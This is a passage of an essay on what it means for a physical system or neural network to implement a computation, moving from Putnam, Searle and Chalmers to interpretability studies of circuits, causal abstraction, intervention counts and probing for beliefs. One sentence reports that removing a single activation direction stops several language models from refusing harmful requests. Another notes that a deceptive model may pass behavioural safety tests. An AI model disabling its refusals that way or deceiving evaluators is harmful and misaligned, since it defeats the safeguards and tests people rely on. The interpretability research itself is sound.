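Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's proof and then tries to block it. Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its changing surroundings keeps affecting it. One example is a machine that alternates between states A and B, as the odd-or-even machine does when it receives only 1s. To show that a rock runs this machine from 12:00 to 12:07, Putnam labels all the physical states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and those from the other three minutes B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, and grouping its states differently could give any other sequence.

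Chalmers objects that the rock's states stand in the wrong relations to each other. If a rock runs the machine, being in state A must reliably lead to state B. But if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state in neither of Putnam's groups. A machine's table may also contain states that never come up in a given run, such as a C that leads to D, and Putnam's grouping does not cover what the rock would do in those. Some critics object that the groups are unnatural, but Chalmers does not rely on that objection because he sees no objective way to separate natural groups from unnatural ones.

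Putnam had already dismissed one appeal to counterfactuals, arguing that it depended on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his own condition needs no such comparison. It requires only that A lead to B in all or most circumstances, as a law of nature would.

The rock needs only a clock and a dial to meet this condition. A clock here is any part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, they can stand for C, D and whatever follows. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never occur. Chalmers therefore accepts that almost anything with a clock and a dial runs every machine that takes no inputs. He concludes that such machines are the wrong model of a mind, because each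 can only follow a fixed path.

Searle reaches a similar conclusion to Putnam's with a less detailed argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he accepts that a computer could simulate a brain but denies that computing is a physical property. He says that under some interpretation, the movements of molecules in his wall match the steps of the word processor WordStar, so whether something computes depends on who is interpreting it. Chalmers replies that the wall almost certainly fails the same condition as the rock, because its molecules would not move as WordStar requires if someone pressed a different key. He agrees that an observer can choose among several true descriptions of a system, but argues that their truth does not depend on the observer.

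*From Maps to Metabolism* renews Searle's complaint using Lerchner's term "abstraction fallacy", which means treating a computational description as a physical process. The charge also applies to mechanistic accounts of computation if they take the description to be part of what the system is, and not just a useful way to describe it. Chalmers's reply does not fully answer this. On his account, whether a system runs a program is an objective matter, but he says that showing that minds arise from running programs is the harder half of the work.

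*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a limited time any open system goes through the states of a given program on one particular run. The importance of this result depends on whether a mind needs more than a single run. Tim Maudlin suggested in 1989 that blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system should not change anyone's experience, although it changes what the system would have done. This is a real difficulty for computational theories of experience, but much less of one for theories of understanding. A recording of a good conversation does not understand the conversation, and the obvious reason is that it could not have responded to a different question.

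### A box with a tape

Putnam's task is harder for machines with inputs, because their next state depends on what they receive as well as on their present state. For these machines he made a more limited claim, that any system with a given set of input-output relations runs every automaton with those relations. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, since having the right outputs would guarantee having the right internal states.

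Chalmers found that this is nearly true if the system also keeps a record of its inputs. The first of the two boxes with identical lamps has two states, while the second counts the 1s modulo 4. If we attach a paper tape to the first box that records every input but affects nothing else, the tape can stand for the second box's state. A tape with zero, four or eight 1s stands for state 0, a tape with one, five or nine stands for state 1, and so on. After any further input, the new tape stands for the correct next state, and the lamp is right too. By the definition Chalmers had been using, the first box now runs the four-state machine, although nothing in it reads the tape.

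Block's lookup-table machine has such a record built in, because its place in the tree of conversations reflects everything the interrogator has typed. It may therefore satisfy the machine table of any speaker whose replies it matches, at least until the tree ends at the end of the hour. That would be a serious problem for functionalists, who had relied on internal states to explain what the lookup table lacks.

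Chalmers's solution is to describe a system as a list of components, each of which must occupy its own region, and to require that any combination of their values lead to the right next combination. The second box stores its count in two bits. One can match these bits to parts of the first box, with the flipping bit as the lower one and the tape as the upper one. This match fits every normal run but fails as soon as someone changes one part by itself. Suppose the tape holds a single 1 and someone resets the flipping bit from 1 to 0. On the next 1, a two-bit counter would go from 00 to 01. The first box goes to 11 instead, because its tape now holds two 1s, which translates into an upper bit of 1.

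Chalmers admits that this definition is too loose in some ways and too strict in others. A system could still meet it trivially if each of its parts recorded the previous state of every part. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times longer after 100 steps, so no such system could exist for long. More importantly, requiring a separate region for each component may exclude real computers, which often move a stored value from one place to another. Giunti (2017) remarks in *What is a physical realization* that neither philosophers nor researchers in cognitive science and AI have agreed on a definition of realisation.

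### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Researchers can change a single part of a neural network as often as they like. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such experiments point to a single explanation. Using a term from statistics, they called an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or, which is whether two bits contain an odd number of 1s. The network has two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, few enough for a computer to check every possible sub-network.

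One common way to explain a network is to look for a circuit that performs the task by itself and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Part of the reason is that a neuron's activation can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 for the input 00, 0.6 for 01 and 10, and 1.1 for 11. If anything above 0.3 counts as "on", the neuron is on when at least one input is 1. If the threshold is 0.8, it is on only when both are 1. An interpretation also has to fit the later neurons, but many combinations of interpretations do.

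Researchers can also start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. Exclusive-or can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these require different intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues searched the same network for two algorithms and found 159 different perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In these matches, the network's output still agreed with the algorithm's when the researchers replaced an intermediate value with the one from another input.

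When the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, up to about four functions. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

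These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. In the machine that keeps three copies of its flipping bit and takes a majority vote, any one copy would give the right answers on its own, so a search for sufficient circuits would find at least three. A complete description of the machine includes all three copies and the vote, so these circuits are not rival theories. Similarly, a network may contain two algorithms because it uses both. But someone who found only one of the 85 circuits and called it *the* mechanism would be claiming far more than the test supports.

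### When the map does the work

Each of the counter's two bits had its own location, but neural networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, each of which also helps store other information. Researchers have therefore had to relax Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. They first translate a layer's activations into a new set of variables, then look for the algorithm's intermediate results among those variables.

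To test a translation, researchers swap values between runs. Suppose a network has read the first two bits of 1101, and the hypothesis is that one of the new variables stores whether the number of 1s so far is odd. They replace that variable's value with its value from a run that began with 10, translate back into activations and let the network continue. The variable now indicates an odd count, and the remaining bits contain one more 1, so the network should output that the total is even, although 1101 has three 1s. If the network's outputs match the algorithm's after all such swaps, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

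Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test can't tell algorithms for the same task apart if the translation can be any reversible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it. The network must have enough neurons to fit the algorithm's steps, every layer must be able to lead to every output, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, so the network keeps a complete record of its inputs, as the box did with its tape, and a complicated enough translation can read that record as anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) draws the same connection to Putnam and Searle, and attributes the problem to the lack of any limit on the maps.

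The proof shows only that such translations exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and gave them sentences to complete. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they looked for has one intermediate result, the order in which the names appear. With a complicated translation, the algorithm matched even untrained models perfectly, though these had random weights and could not do the task.

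A random network cannot determine who received the mango, so the translation must have supplied the answer. It could do this because the researchers had trained it on what the algorithm would output. The translation performed the computation that the theory attributed to the system, much as Anderson's translations let sentences imitate mental images.

Several restrictions could prevent this. The most common is to allow only linear translations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. Under this restriction, the match in the largest model became nearly perfect only after the model had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues point out that networks don't necessarily store information linearly, and cite as evidence that some language models represent numbers on a helix. Another option is to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, though nobody has a principled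 way to decide how much complexity is too much.

Testing the translation on new material seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the match broke down. Chalmers's objection to the rock is similar, since a grouping of states fitted to one run does not predict the next. Likewise, a translation fitted to Juana and Kristi may not work for other people. A fair test should also include an untrained network as a control, because a method that finds the algorithm there would have found it anywhere. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out and pass several different kinds of test.

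None of these restrictions guarantees that only one explanation will survive, but under them most claims about the mechanisms of most networks would fail.

### How many trials a claim needs

Even with a fixed set of parts and a fixed test, researchers can run only a limited number of experiments. He and colleagues worked out how many experiments a claim about mechanism requires, starting with the two systems from before, one with integrated information of 0.28 bits and the other with zero.

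The system with 0.28 bits is a recurrent network of four units. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of the other three were on, and it follows this rule 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the unit. The other system is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the effects of the three other starting values cancel out because each reaches the output twice. The output therefore matches the input about 57.8% of the time, the same rate as after two steps along the chain.

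At that delay, the outputs of the two systems follow exactly the same probabilities, so no number of trials can distinguish them by output alone. Recording a single unit in the middle can. Suppose the first and third units start on and the fourth starts off. In the chain, the second unit copies the first, so it will probably be on after one step. In the recurrent network, it receives input from an even number of active units, so it will probably be off. When He and colleagues allowed for a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording this kind of internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

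The general rule is that a reliable test of a true claim needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. Here α is the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim if it is false. D* measures how much each trial tells the experimenter, on average, about the difference between the actual mechanism and the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3. If each trial provides 0.17 units of information, the minimum is about 17 trials, and if each provides 0.003, it is about 1,000. If D* is zero, no number of trials will do.

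The figure of 17 applies to choosing between two known systems. To show that an unknown system has integrated information above a threshold, an experimenter has to rule out every mechanism below that threshold, and establishing one such claim took about 53,000 trials. Incomplete recordings can make the task impossible. With one of four units unrecorded, systems whose integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits could produce identical data.

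The example is also narrower than full input-output equivalence, because the two systems match only at the chosen delay. He and his colleagues prove that every recurrent network has such a counterpart for any chosen delay, and this proof gives the unfolding argument an exact form.

### Certified circuits

He and colleagues applied the same rule to circuits. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a string of six bits contains an odd number of 1s, and all 30 got every string right. The researchers then copied the values of some hidden neurons from one run to another to find the smallest set that carried the tally at least 90% of the time. That set had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

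Language models varied in the same way. Here the components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry out attention. Researchers trained one small model ten times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Each time, it learned to identify who received the gift, with accuracy between 91% and 99%. One head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, but four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads. The mechanism can also change while behaviour stays much the same. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% while the share of cases in which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%.

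For their main test, He and colleagues used seven larger models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each experiment, they registered a claim, such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time", and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to establish it. They tested 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. They also certified, with at most 200 queries per model, that removing one direction from the activations of five models stops them from refusing most harmful requests.

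Researchers are often less careful, trying a circuit on a batch of prompts and reporting the success rate as if it were exact. He and colleagues simulated this practice for claims that were false by half a percentage point. The claims passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The first figure is unsurprising, since a set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on more than 90 of 100 random prompts nearly two times in five. Claims close to the threshold also take the most trials to check properly, because halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number needed.

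The certified claims are modest enough to avoid the problem of multiple circuits. "Some set of at most three heads is enough" can be true of several sets at once, so it is compatible with everything Méloux and colleagues found. In some cases, He and colleagues also certified that no smaller set would do, which establishes the size of the smallest circuit but not which heads are in it. A list of heads also doesn't show what algorithm they carry out. The method treats the heads as given and needs no elaborate translation, so the result about unrestricted maps does not undermine it. That result would matter if someone used the same statistics to certify claims about variables found with an unrestricted translation, because those claims would be empty however precisely they were tested.

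### Beliefs, acceptances and electric fish

The claim that three attention heads carry a name is much weaker than the claim that a model believes something. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that evidence from inside a model cannot establish the second claim without a careful study of the model's behaviour.

Researchers who look for beliefs in a model usually train a probe to tell from its activations whether a sentence is true. To count as a belief, the state the probe finds should be accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, appear across subjects and guide what the model does. Early results were fragile, and one probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later work found two directions in the activations, one for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. A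 probe may even have found something other than truth, such as what experts widely believe, if the two coincide in the training sentences.

Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing and accepting. When preparing a quote, a builder may accept that a roof will need replacing without believing it. Both states guide action, apply across subjects and have to fit with other things the builder thinks. But a belief should change with the evidence and not with the stakes alone, whereas an acceptance may change with the stakes. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the person does. Probes that sort true sentences from false ones do not test for this difference.

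They take their model from neuroscience, where watching an animal's behaviour helped researchers find a mechanism inside it. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field, and change their signals when another fish's field interferes. Researchers learned a good deal about this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that these broad signals mostly serve communication and that prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

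For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the conversation, the instructions, the available tools and the amount of earlier text. They cite a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, in which models gave opinions on topics such as banning single-use plastics and then made related choices, such as between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had debated a topic or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. That result is useful to anyone who relies on such a model, whether or not it has beliefs. Friedman and Duede also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested.

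Friedman and Duede do not dismiss research on internal workings, but say it gives only part of the answer, and not the largest part. Their argument is strong against ascribing a belief from a probe alone. It is weaker as a reason to put behaviour first in general, because researchers can record activations in all the varied situations that the two describe. The probing studies lack variety in their experiments, but a purely behavioural study could have the same fault. Behavioural evidence alone also faces the limit that He and colleagues made precise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a deceptive model may pass behavioural safety tests, but they also warn that partial understanding of a model's internals can give false confidence. They discuss how the two kinds of evidence can support each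 other.

Suppose researchers open a simple machine and find a bit that flips at every step, but they have only fed it 1s. The bit could be counting 1s or counting steps, and recording it more accurately would not show which. An input containing a 0 would, because the bit flips on a 0 only if it is counting steps. The researchers can then reverse the bit themselves and check whether the machine's answer changes, which shows whether the machine uses it. They could test a supposed belief in a model the same way, by varying the evidence and the stakes while monitoring the model's choices and the direction that the probe found. If the direction shifts when only the stakes change, it is probably not recording a belief, however well it separates true sentences from false ones.
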